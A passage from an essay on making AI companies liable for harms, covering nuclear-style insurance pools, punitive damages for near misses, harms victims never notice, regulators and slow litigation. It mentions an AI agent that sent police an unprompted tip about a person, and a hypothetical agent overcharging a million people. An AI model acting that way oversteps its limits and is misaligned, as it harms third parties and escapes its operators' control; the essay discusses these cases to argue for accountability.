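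Governments have dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each US nuclear plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion, and the law limits the industry's liability to about that amount. AI companies could build a similar fund, but with a similar limit, someone else would again have to bear the losses above it.

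The law professor Gabriel Weil suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts could award punitive damages for smaller accidents that came close to something much worse. A company would then pay for the catastrophic risk while it still had money. Current law makes this difficult. States generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. Someone who lost $100,000 could therefore rarely recover $1 million in punitive damages, even if the same mistake might have cost the public billions.

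### What the courts never see

The actual Philadelphia tip harmed nobody, so it would produce no damages even under Weil's proposal. The company took the same precautions as in the version that named Dunn, and the outcomes differed only by luck. Lawsuits don't make a company pay for a mistake like this, even though it is a clear warning of the next one.

Lawsuits also depend on victims noticing that they have been harmed. Suppose an AI agent gives the police a tip about someone, and a contractor stops calling that person as a result. A person who doesn't know why the calls stopped won't look for the tip. Other harms are too small for each victim to sue over, as when an agent overcharges a million people by 50 cents each. Class actions and regulators can help in such cases if someone has the records.

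A regulator can act before anyone is hurt, by requiring tests, inspecting containment or stopping a dangerous experiment. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, who said Anthropic's disclosure showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification". But regulators usually know less about a system than the company that built it, and they may write rules for models that are already outdated. Liability makes a company pay for failures that an inspector did not think to look for, so it remains useful even under close regulation.

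Litigation is also slow. The appeal in *Benavides* is still pending more than seven years after the crash. An AI company would replace its models many times in that period, so a jury might find a model defective after everyone had stopped using it.
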